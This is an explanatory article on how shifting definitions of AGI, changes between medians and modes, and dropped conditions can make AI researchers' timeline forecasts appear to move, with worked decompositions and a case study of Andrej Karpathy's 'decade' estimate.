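# Changing definitions of AGI and apparent changes in researchers' timeline estimates

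## What a timeline estimate says and how its date can move

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Forecasters most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad human-level ability. When a forecaster's date for AGI moves from 2027 to 2030, the forecaster may now expect slower progress, as readers usually assume. The forecaster may also be predicting a different event or giving a different kind of estimate.

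The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. He was writing about international security and meant AI "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. METR, which evaluates AI systems, quotes this wording in a short survey of definitions. Later writers used the term more loosely, to distinguish the general systems they hoped for from the narrow ones they had, such as spam filters.

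The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, writing in 2026, argues that this looseness did little harm while every version of AGI was far off. If abilities had risen evenly, AI would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI has been "jagged", well ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, so it may meet one definition years before the next. Toner notes that serious people announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. These views differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they define AGI differently.

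### The five parts of an estimate

A complete estimate includes the forecaster's name, the date they stated it, the target event, the number reported, and any conditions attached. The target event is what the forecaster assigned a date or probability to, as they defined it at the time. Ideally, the definition includes written resolution criteria, which are the conditions that decide whether the event has happened.

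One example is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives 2027 as his November 2023 median for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. The estimate includes a person, the date he stated it, an event and a kind of number (a median), but no condition.

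Many public statements about AGI give much less information. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Unless a speaker specifies what event would count as reaching AGI, nobody can check the claim or compare it with what the same speaker says a year later.

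A timeline estimate may be a single year or a probability by a given year. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%, under a definition written out for the purpose. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave probabilities for three different years. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Together, these probabilities show how uncertain he was about the date, which "2060" alone would have hidden.

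A forecast's conditions are the easiest part to lose when it is retold. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2026 that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years "if the exponential continues". He immediately added that this was not certain. A reporter who leaves out the "if" presents the forecast as unconditional.

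### Median and mode

The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event has happened, and the mode is the single most likely year. The two coincide in a symmetrical distribution, but AI forecasts are rarely symmetrical, because the event cannot come earlier than now and can come very late or never. The AI Futures Project also cites its expectation that computing power and the research workforce will grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads the uncertainty in the late tail over more years.

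Suppose an invented forecaster, Marsh, writes down these chances at the end of 2026:

| Arrival | Chance in this period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 11% | 35% |
| 2030 | 8% | 43% |
| 2031 | 6% | 49% |
| 2032 | 5% | 54% |
| 2033–2040 | 26% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | |

Marsh's mode is 2028, the year with the largest single share. Her median falls early in 2032, where the running total passes 50%. "AGI in 2028" and "AGI in 2032" are both fair summaries of this table, four years apart, and someone who hears only the earlier one may not guess that Marsh sees a 76% chance of 2028 ending without AGI. (She cannot give an average date at all, since part of her probability sits on "never".)

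A change in the forecast can also move the median without moving the mode. If Marsh takes six points of probability from 2029–2031 and spreads them over 2033–2040, her median moves to 2033 and her mode stays at 2028. Something like this happened while Kokotajlo and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*. His median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, went from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year "and because it would be annoying to change". Other team members had later medians. The team has not always kept the two terms separate. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that they had tried to write down what was most likely, and that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

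Forecasters who use a computer model can also report the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. The AI Futures Project warns that this date can differ considerably from the median of many simulated runs. Either date may also differ from what the forecaster believes after allowing for the model's faults.

### How the date can move while the belief stays put

Any of the five parts can change while the forecaster's opinion about a fixed event does not. Here is Marsh again, with one invented case for each:

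- A new target event: in 2026 she gives 2032 for AI that can do any remote job, and in 2027 she gives 2038 for AI that can do any job at all, having held both views all along.
- A switch from mode to median: she tells one interviewer "2028" and the next "2032", reading both from the same table.
- A new condition: her median goes from 2032 to 2030 "if governments don't intervene", because she had always allowed two years for intervention.
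- Another person's number: a newspaper that printed her 2032 last year now prints her co-author's 2036 as hers.
- A repeated horizon: she says "ten years away" in 2016 and "ten years away" in 2026.

According to the AI Futures Project, newspapers covering *AI 2027* compared an old mode with a new median and credited one author's figures to another.

The same group has since added a condition to its forecasts. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some authors were explicitly assuming that they did not. The group announced that all its future forecasts would be conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. That change alone should give an earlier date for any author who had been allowing for delay.

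The repeated horizon is harder to interpret. Taken literally, Marsh's date has moved ten years later, so her belief about the date has changed. But this can happen even if her belief about the chance of a breakthrough each year stays the same. Suppose she thinks that every year brings a 6.7% chance of the necessary breakthrough, however long people have already waited. The chance of ten years passing without it is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about one half, so her median is ten years away. If those ten years pass with no breakthrough and she still believes in the 6.7%, her median is again ten years away. Or she may only ever have meant "not soon" by "ten years".

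Amodei's dates are somewhat like this. In October 2024, he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026, he repeated the definition word for word and wrote, as though restating the earlier essay, that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, which by then meant 2027 or 2028. Both times he gave an early possibility and said it could take much longer, so neither figure is a median.

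Karnofsky instead kept the date fixed and let the horizon shrink. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In 2021, he estimated a more than 10% chance within 15 years. Both horizons end in 2036, so the change from 20 years to 15 does not by itself show that he had become more bullish.

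AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a revision that seems to reflect only a change of belief. Over about three months, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster, the milestone and the kind of number all stayed the same. Many other revisions combine a change of event with a change of belief. Simple arithmetic can separate the two if the forecaster gave dates for both the old and new events at the same time.

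### Four families of target event

Most of the events that people date under the name of AGI, or close to it, belong to one of four families.

Economic definitions are based on the work AI can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Definitions based on human-level generality compare AI with the whole range of a person's mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Definitions based on transformative impact concern AI's consequences. Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and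 can run in millions of copies.

Powerful AI is the most demanding of the ability-based definitions. A system that met it would very probably match a well-educated adult on mental tasks, and would outperform people at most computer work. Whether it would also outperform them at most economically valuable work depends partly on how much physical labour one includes, because the system Amodei describes has no body, though it can control robots.

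Karnofsky thought AGI would likely count as transformative AI. His longer definition of transformative AI included AI that could do the tasks of most full-time jobs, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker. But AI could also be transformative without being AGI. AI that could only read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up research enough to transform the world while lacking many human abilities.

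It is harder to predict whether AI will first meet a definition based on generality or one based on economic work. *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the way to its threshold for AGI. It found both models, which newer ones have since overtaken, especially weak at storing long-term memories. That weakness might prevent a system from taking over a great deal of paid work, or it might not, and the definitions alone do not settle which.

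The sharpest dispute is over how AI capability leads to impact. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that crossing an agreed capability threshold would not by itself change the economy, because industries first need many complementary innovations to use the technology productively. Amodei accepts a milder version of this. He places the great benefits in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and lists what would hold them back, including the fixed speed of biological experiments, missing data, and laws and habits. His view therefore also implies that the dates for the ability and its effects should be years apart. In its charter, however, OpenAI expected "broad societal impact before AGI", although broad impact is a much lower bar than a new industrial revolution.

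Karnofsky's own short definition requires AI to bring about a transition, while parts of his longer one require only that AI be *capable* of certain work. He noted that neither strictly implies the other. Later writers were often vaguer. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticized writers for leaving unclear how much change they meant, or for meaning a different amount than earlier writers did.

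### Raised and lowered bars

A definition can also tighten or loosen while its name stays the same. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines meet the existing definition. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes the cycle: someone proposes a test that apparently only an intelligent being could pass, a program passes it, and people look at how the program works and decide the test never required intelligence. Then they propose another test, amid complaints about "moving goalposts".

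The complaint is only partly fair. Chess was treated as a test of reasoning, but a search program mastered it without anything like general reasoning. GPT-4 likewise passed the bar exam, which was treated as a test of the ability to practise law, without the memory and reliability that a lawyer needs. People who then asked for a harder test were still asking about the ability they had originally cared about.

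Others complain that the definition of AGI is being loosened. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and objects that businesses promising it within a few quarters usually rely on a much lower bar. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the definition has been reasonably clear for a long time. His own 2023 definition requires resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's, and he says that Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who helped coin the term, both approved it.

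That agreement is limited. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying, "We got AGI when we started to have language." Agüera y Arcas means the early large language models, which were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended range of tasks. He also observes that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. By his own definition AGI has already arrived, but someone who gradually shifts towards the superintelligence definition will give later and later dates, even if their view of how fast AI is improving never changes.

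## Separating a change of definition from a change of belief

If a forecaster's date for AGI moves from 2050 to 2032, we can split the revision into a change of definition and a change of belief as long as we also know what date she would give today for AGI under her original definition.

Write M1(D1) for the median she stated at the first date under the old definition, and M2(D2) for the median she stated later under the new one. The number after M marks when she spoke and the number after D marks which event she meant, so M2(D1) is her later opinion about the old event. Subtracting M2(D1) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged:

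M2(D2) − M1(D1) = [M2(D2) − M2(D1)] + [M2(D1) − M1(D1)]

The left-hand bracket compares two definitions on a single day. Her beliefs are the same throughout, so this part is definitional drift. The right-hand bracket compares two days under a single definition, and this part is the change of belief. A minus sign means an earlier date. (The numbers must all be medians, with the same conditions attached, or other kinds of change will leak into both brackets.)

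Suppose an invented forecaster, Reyes, gave dates for both definitions both times:

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | 2050 | 2042 |
| Later statement | 2038 | 2032 |

Newspapers would report 2050 and then 2032, a change of −18 years. If we hold the old event fixed, Reyes's belief moved from 2050 to 2038, or −12 years, and the remaining −6 is drift. But we could just as well hold the new event fixed, using M1(D2), the date she first gave for it:

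M2(D2) − M1(D1) = [M2(D2) − M1(D2)] + [M1(D2) − M1(D1)]

Now the change of belief is −10 years (2042 to 2032) and the drift is −8 (2050 to 2042). Both calculations are correct, but they give the same result only when the gap between the two definitions stays the same, and here it shrank from eight years to six. Reyes came to expect faster progress, which shortens both the wait for the easier milestone and the further wait for the harder one. Two of the eighteen years therefore depend on both the change of belief and the change of definition.

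### The same problem in demography and economics

Demographers and economists have faced a similar ambiguity for decades. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for explaining why two populations have different death rates. One population may have more old people, or its people may be more likely to die at any given age. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately used regression to split wage gaps in a similar way. Researchers now often call these methods the "Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition", although Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the other and find the joint name misleading. *An Application of the Oaxaca-Blinder Decomposition to the Price Deflation Problem* (Aizcorbe and de Haan, 2024) applies the technique to average prices, which can rise because of inflation or because the goods have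 improved. Similarly, a researcher's AGI timeline may change because their opinion has changed or because they now define AGI differently.

Kitagawa's two-part version takes simple averages, which for Reyes gives −7 years for the change of definition and −11 for the change of belief. Her three-part version separates out the interaction, giving −8 for definition, −12 for belief and +2 for the interaction. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) argues for keeping the interaction separate by comparing it to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. It would be odd to credit the pleasure of drinking the coffee to one or the other based on which went into the cup first.

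Worse, averaging also hides cases where the two calculations have opposite signs. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows this with hospital records. Among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences between the men's and women's condition on admission added 2.1 points to this gap when weighted by their effect on women. When weighted by their effect on men, they reduced it by 0.7 points, though that figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With ordinary linear regression, the sign reversed in 27 of the 139 patient groups tested, but only two of the reversals were significant at the 5% level. The paper recommends always reporting both calculations.

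Whether a forecaster's timeline has shortened or lengthened can depend on which definition is used to measure the change. Suppose a forecaster first expects automated coding in 2030 and expert-level AI in 2032, then later expects them in 2029 and 2036. If he publishes only the expert-level date the first time and only the coding date the second, his published forecast moves three years earlier, from 2032 to 2029. Measured on expert-level AI, his belief moved four years later, and drift in the definition accounts for −7 years. Measured on coding, his belief moved one year earlier, and drift accounts for −2 years. His opinions are coherent, since he now expects coding sooner but thinks the remaining progress to expert-level AI will take longer. Averaging the two changes in belief gives a delay of a year and a half, which is wrong for both milestones.

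### Re-rating the past by today's standard

Health researchers face a version of this problem, which they call response shift, when patients' own definitions change. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and others of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course, but in interviews they described it as beneficial. Howard's explanation was that they had acquired a stricter idea of what counts as dogmatic. He proposed a "then-test", in which participants rate their earlier selves again, straight after the course, by their present standard.

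*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rates his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 after it, but looking back thinks the 8 should have been a 6. In the notation used for Reyes, the 8 is M1(D1), the 5 is M2(D2) and the 6 is M1(D2). Of the three-point drop in his scores, one point is pain relief and two are a change in how he uses the scale. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) give the same arithmetic in *Critical examination of current response shift methods and proposal for advancing new methods*. They note that it assumes the patient applies the same standard to the 5 and the 6, and accurately remembers how he felt before treatment.

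*Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) found little support for either assumption when 24 cancer patients thought aloud while answering. The typical patient was looking back about six weeks. Only 60 of 162 then-test answers matched the original ones in both the period the patient had in mind and the description of how things had been. One man, asked about the week before his first interview, described his life before his diagnosis. In four of the five mental steps the researchers coded, patients also reasoned less consistently between the two later ratings than between the original "before" and "after" ratings.

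A forecaster asked in 2026 for M1(D2), what she would have said in 2022 about today's definition of AGI, has to look back four years rather than six weeks. She may also apply what Vanier and colleagues call an implicit theory of change, by starting from her present opinion, deciding whether she is the sort of person who has changed her mind, and inferring her old opinion from that. Asking for M2(D1), her current estimate under the old definition, is much safer because the old definition may still exist in writing and she only has to apply her current beliefs to it. If the old event has already happened, M2(D1) is the date it happened. This is a practical reason to prefer the calculation that holds the old event fixed, unless somebody wrote down M1(D2) at the time.

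The AI Futures Project's record of its own forecasts includes something like a then-test. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo answered a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, giving a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The group converts this to a median of perhaps 2070 for AGI, which it now equates with TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It acknowledges that the Metaculus question might resolve before TED-AI arrives, but says Kokotajlo had understood the question to mean something like TED-AI. If so, there is no change of definition to correct for. This may well be right, though it seems to depend on his memory of how he read a question eight years ago.

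One of the alternatives that Sébille and colleagues review does not rely on memory. Patients rate a fixed description of an imaginary person's health on several occasions, and if the rating changes, their standard has changed. A forecaster could likewise say each year whether the same description of an AI system would count as AGI. Her answers would reveal a change in her definition, but not how many years that change had added to or taken off her timeline estimate.

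### What two published dates leave open

The public record usually contains only M1(D1) and M2(D2), and the difference between them combines the change of definition with any change of belief. From 2050 and 2032 alone, a reader could attribute all eighteen years to drift, or none of them. The two dates are even consistent with Reyes having moved her estimate for the old definition later, to 2055, while adopting a new definition so much easier to meet that her published date still moved earlier.

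When the target event stays the same, all of the change in an estimate is a change of belief. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt updated his probabilities for the full automation of AI research and development, when AI could do that work without human researchers. Over the year, they fell from about 25% to about 15% for automation by the start of 2029, and from about 50% to 45% for automation by the start of 2033. These are probabilities by a fixed year, not medians, but the same subtraction applies.

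One way to separate a change of definition from a change of belief is to compare the dates that one person gives at the same time for two definitions. In April 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, the median estimate of Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, was 2030 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, and 2031 for TED-AI. By January 2026 his median for TED-AI was 2035, four years later than before. Comparing that date with his earlier 2030 estimate for a superhuman coder would make the change in his beliefs look like five years, because it would include the one-year difference between the definitions.

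### What order alone settles

Even without side-by-side estimates, it can be enough to know whether the bar went up or down. Say that the bar rose if anything that meets the new definition also meets the old one. A coherent forecaster cannot then think the new event likelier than the old one by any given date, so her median for the new event cannot be the earlier of the two:

M2(D1) ≤ M2(D2)

Subtract M1(D1) from both sides:

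M2(D1) − M1(D1) ≤ M2(D2) − M1(D1)

On the left is her change of belief about the old event, and on the right is the change in her published date. If the published date came five years closer, the right-hand side is −5, and her belief must have shortened by at least five years. The same holds for her belief about the new event, since M1(D2) cannot be earlier than M1(D1) either. So the choice between the two calculations, which mattered so much for Reyes, makes no difference to this result. Turning the inequalities round covers a bar that fell:

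| | Published date came closer | Published date receded |
|---|---|---|
| **Bar rose** | Belief shortened by at least the published change | Ambiguous: belief may have moved either way, but lengthened by no more than the published change |
| **Bar fell** | Ambiguous: belief may have moved either way, but shortened by no more than the published change | Belief lengthened by at least the published change |

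In the ambiguous cases, drift in the definition of AGI would move the date in the direction it actually moved, so it could explain the whole change. Examples are Reyes, who lowered the bar and gave an earlier date, and Dario Amodei, who raised his bar and gave a later one.

Lifland's early forecasts show a change of belief despite the change of definition. In 2020 he gave a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus. He no longer knows what he then thought about AGI, but says it was "probably later". In January 2024 his AGI median was 2038. His date had moved closer even though the bar was higher, so his timeline had shortened by at least three years. The true figure is probably much larger, because in 2021 he was giving about 2060 for transformative AI. The ordering result gives a reliable minimum for the change in belief, but it is often well below the actual change.

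This comparison works for medians and any other percentile, but not for modes, because the most likely year for a harder event can come before the most likely year for an easier one. Some new definitions are also neither clearly harder nor clearly easier than the old ones. If a forecaster switches from "does most paid work" to "matches a well-educated adult", we can't tell from the two dates whether her beliefs changed unless she has said which she expects first.

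### Ranking the evidence for drift

The best evidence that a definition changed is the forecaster's own statement that it did, ideally made at the time. Side-by-side estimates are the next best evidence, followed by a documented change of wording and then an outsider's inference.

A forecaster's bare statement about whether her definition changed ranks above side-by-side estimates because it shows whether she moved from one definition to the other. Only the estimates can show how many years the difference between the definitions accounts for, but they don't show that she switched. Her statement can also correct a conclusion drawn from the wording alone. In the case of Kokotajlo's 2018 answer, someone who compared the Metaculus question with the definition of TED-AI would conclude that the bar had risen, but by the group's account he had meant much the same thing all along. When the forecaster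 is silent, a change of wording is still useful because it may show which way the bar moved, which is all the ordering result requires.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, published in April 2026, is an example of the weakest kind of evidence, as its author acknowledges. The author sensibly charted only people who had made at least two forecasts, because a group's average can change just because different people are answering. Forecasts had to use a definition close to the automation of most purely cognitive work. The author was "pretty generous" about this, and calls it very debatable whether a superhuman coder is AGI in the sense that automating 99% of remote work would be. Everyone on the chart who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Changing definitions could explain this only if all of them had lowered their bar for AGI within those few months,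 which seems unlikely, so the direction of the change is fairly believable. The size of any one person's revision is less believable, because the choice of milestone can affect the date. In April 2025, Lifland's forecasts for two of the accepted milestones were a year apart.

### When a new definition carries a new belief

People may change a definition because of a belief about the world. *Broad timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that its milestones are vague but keeps them because its aim is to forecast "when one has to have one's AI-related impact by". AGI is then a stand-in for another event that the forecaster cares about. If she discovers that an easier milestone would be enough to cause that event, she will naturally start forecasting when that milestone will arrive instead. Ajeya Cotra did this when she concluded that automating AI research could transform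 the world without everything else being automated.

Suppose Reyes cares about when it becomes too late to influence how AI turns out, and expects that point to come two years after whichever milestone she thinks is sufficient for it. At first she thinks it requires the old milestone, so she expects it in 2052. Later she decides the new, easier milestone is enough, so she expects it in 2034. The entire eighteen-year shift is a change of belief, yet the split assigns six or eight of those years to drift.

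This is a good objection to treating drift as mere wordplay, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. Reyes brought her date for the old event forward by only twelve years, and anyone who was relying on that date needs to know this. The objection shows that there was also a third event. The remedy is to name that event and ask for its date on both occasions, as with any other target event.

Other redefinitions don't reflect a new belief about causes. Marsh's switch from remote jobs to all jobs was simply drift. A forecaster's priorities can also change, as patients' do. Vanier and colleagues give the example of someone left with lasting motor deficits after a crash, whose quality of life may come to depend more on friendships than on physical ability.

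The numbers alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* (Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2023) concludes that none of the existing quantitative methods can attribute its result unequivocally to a change of meaning, and calls for more research on how people arrive at their answers. For timelines, that means looking for the reasons a forecaster gave when she changed her definition. If she gave none, the drift figure shows how much of the change in her estimate, in years, accompanied the new wording, but not why she adopted it.

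## Economically valuable work

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention minds or intelligence, and in principle someone with good enough labour statistics could tell whether it had been met. Reporters immediately turned it into a different test. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) said that OpenAI wanted to make machines "smarter than people".

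A forecaster who adopts the charter's wording still has to settle several things that OpenAI left open, including whether to count tasks or jobs. "Most" presumably means more than half. An AI that could do 80% of the tasks in every job, but no job from start to finish, would easily pass that threshold if we counted tasks but score zero if we counted jobs. In surveys, AI researchers also give far later dates for whole occupations than for tasks.

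The charter also doesn't say whether "work" includes physical work such as bricklaying and nursing. Many forecasters leave it out, so AI could meet their definitions before good robots exist. "Outperform" seems to refer to what AI can do, even if nobody uses it. Other economic definitions require AI to actually replace workers, which can take years after it becomes able to do their jobs because employers can be slow to adopt it. OpenAI didn't specify whether the systems must outperform the average worker or the best one, or at what cost, so an AI that did a bookkeeper's job superbly for ten times the salary would count as outperforming the bookkeeper.

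Marsh, the invented forecaster, expects AI that can do any remote job in 2032 and any job at all in 2038. Here is what she might say about some easier events:

| What she counts as AGI | Her median |
|---|---|
| AI can do most of the tasks in remote jobs | 2029 |
| AI can do most remote jobs from start to finish | 2031 |
| Employers have handed most remote jobs over to AI | 2034 |
| AI can do most jobs of every kind, physical ones included | 2036 |

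Her dates run over seven years, on one set of beliefs, and she could quote the charter in support of any of them.

### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published the transcript as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy recalls that when OpenAI started, AGI meant a system that could do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better". He says he has "stuck to that definition forever" while other people made up new ones.

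Karpathy's version differs slightly from the charter's definition. It is harder to meet in that AI must be able to do any task rather than most work, but easier in that AI only has to match people rather than outperform them. Karpathy was already at Tesla when the charter came out, so he is probably remembering how people talked in OpenAI's first years.

He then complained that people leave out physical work all the time, a "concession" he called "pretty major". He said he didn't know the numbers, but guessed that 10% to 20% of the economy is purely knowledge work that someone could do from home. Even that, he added, would be worth a few trillion dollars in the United States alone.

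The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought Karpathy's guess of 10–20% was far too low. He cites a McKinsey figure that 31% of American workers were knowledge workers in 2010, and an AI model's estimate that 30–35% of work is purely knowledge work and 12–17% purely manual. If half of the remaining work is also knowledge work, the total is about 60% of tasks. If those tasks are worth twice as much as the others, they account for 1.2 parts in 1.6, or 75%, of the value. This calculation is very rough, and its result depends heavily on the assumed half and the assumed doubling. It also counts the knowledge tasks inside every job, whereas Karpathy was guessing at jobs that consist only of knowledge work. For those jobs alone, the disagreement is between 10–20% and about a third.

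If the charter is taken literally, whether physical work can delay AGI depends on digital work's share of economic value, which forecasters rarely state. If that share is 75%, an AI with no body could pass the halfway mark by outperforming people at more than two-thirds of digital work. If it is 20%, or even 35%, no AI could pass without doing physical work.

### How much the definition explains

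The order of the conversation suggests that Karpathy gave a later date than his peers because of problems with agents, not because he was waiting for robots. Patel began by asking why Karpathy had spoken of a "decade of agents", and then what exactly would take a decade. Karpathy answered that it was getting agents to work at all, where an agent is something like an employee or an intern that one might hire. He said that they were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input, could not use a computer properly, and forgot what people told them. He said it would take "about a decade to work through all of those issues".

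Every item on that list is a defect in digital work. He discussed physical work more than an hour later, when asked how to chart progress, and said he expected its automation "some amount of time later" than that of digital work. His ten-year estimate therefore already seems to leave out physical work, which is the concession he objected to. If so, his date for AGI in the original sense should be later than 2035, and removing physical work from his definition would not bring him closer to people with shorter timelines.

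Differing definitions of "agent" probably explain more of the disagreement. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before he wrote *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), in which he noted that Karpathy defined the term differently. Mowshowitz thought ten years was "an eternity" for useful agents but less strange for full AGI, and he wondered whether Karpathy would only count something close to an AGI as an agent. Part of the disagreement over whether this is the "year" or the "decade" of agents is therefore about whether an agent is a program that usefully carries out tasks or one that can work as a colleague.

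The remaining disagreement is about the technology. Patel asked Karpathy why he had said a decade and not one year or fifty. Karpathy replied that he had watched predictions turn out for about 15 years, that the problems were tractable but difficult, and that if he averaged it out, "it just feels like a decade to me". He had worked on web-browsing agents at OpenAI and later decided that the work had come far too early, because the language models it needed did not exist yet. He expected progress to keep coming from small improvements in everything, including data, chips and algorithms, with no one factor dominating. Mowshowitz thinks this is the crux. He objects that AI already speeds up AI research and that investment has grown enormously, so 2025 to 2035 should not look like 2015 to 2025.

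The size of the gap depends on whose timelines Karpathy's are compared with. He later wrote that his were "5-10X pessimistic" next to those at a San Francisco AI house party, which would put the partygoers' estimates at one to two years. Mowshowitz's own circle expected roughly four to ten years, the upper end of which matches Karpathy's ten. Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy thought ten years would ordinarily count as a "very bullish timeline".

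In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Miessler (2025) attributed the whole difference between his timeline and Karpathy's to definitions. He defined AGI as an AI system that can replace human knowledge workers, and his test was whether companies were actually replacing them. By that standard, he expected AGI before 2028. He said Karpathy was not wrong, only "focused on the wrong thing". He set the bar at the worst half of the workforce, which he said had not improved at all since ChatGPT came out.

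But Miessler's argument includes a factual claim that Karpathy would dispute. Miessler thinks companies can build around a model's defects, so that the missing abilities "won't matter". For instance, if a model cannot hold all of a firm's documents at once, the firm can give it a system for searching them. Karpathy's benchmark was an intern, which is hardly a higher bar than a mediocre employee, and he thought the missing abilities were exactly why nobody could hire an AI intern. Even if both men were forecasting when AI could replace a mediocre office worker, their estimates would presumably still be years apart.

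Their standards of evidence also differ. When Karpathy looked for signs of AGI in the economy, he started with call centres, where the work is digital, repetitive and self-contained. Even there, he expected AI to handle about 80% of the volume while people handled the rest and supervised teams of AIs. If companies did replace their staff, he would wait a year or two to see whether they rehired them. He also pointed to Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would lose their jobs. Computer vision became very good at reading scans, but the number of radiologists grew because the job also involves dealing with patients and many other messy tasks.

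### Did the decade survive December?

Two months after the interview, Karpathy tried the newest coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". The podcast host Rob Wiblin opens *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* with this as an example of someone who "completely reversed his view". That slightly overstates the change, because in October Karpathy had also called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said that he used them every day. He used the word "slop" for what they produced when left to write whole programs, an approach he had found useless while building an unusual piece of software of his own.

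His opinion of the tools did change, though, and he has described the change many times. In notes on his new way of working, quoted in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he called it a "net huge improvement" but also predicted a flood of low-quality AI output, a "slopacolypse". Willison (2026) quotes his February remark that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In March he told the *No Priors* podcast that he had hardly typed a line of code since December, which Ma (2026) made the headline of *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*. He gave a talk that spring, again about how people build software, and posted it with an AI-written digest as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*.

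None of these remarks is about AGI or gives a date for it. In the March interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, Karpathy said that working with an agent was like talking to a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old at once. Agents would "move mountains" for hours on a programming task, yet when he asked for a joke, he got the same one as three or four years earlier. He took this as a sign that skill at coding was not spreading to everything else. He still described continual learning, which he had named as a bottleneck in October, as an undeveloped science, and still expected physical work to lag behind digital work. He said the long-run future of jobs was "really hard to forecast" and that he was not a professional at it.

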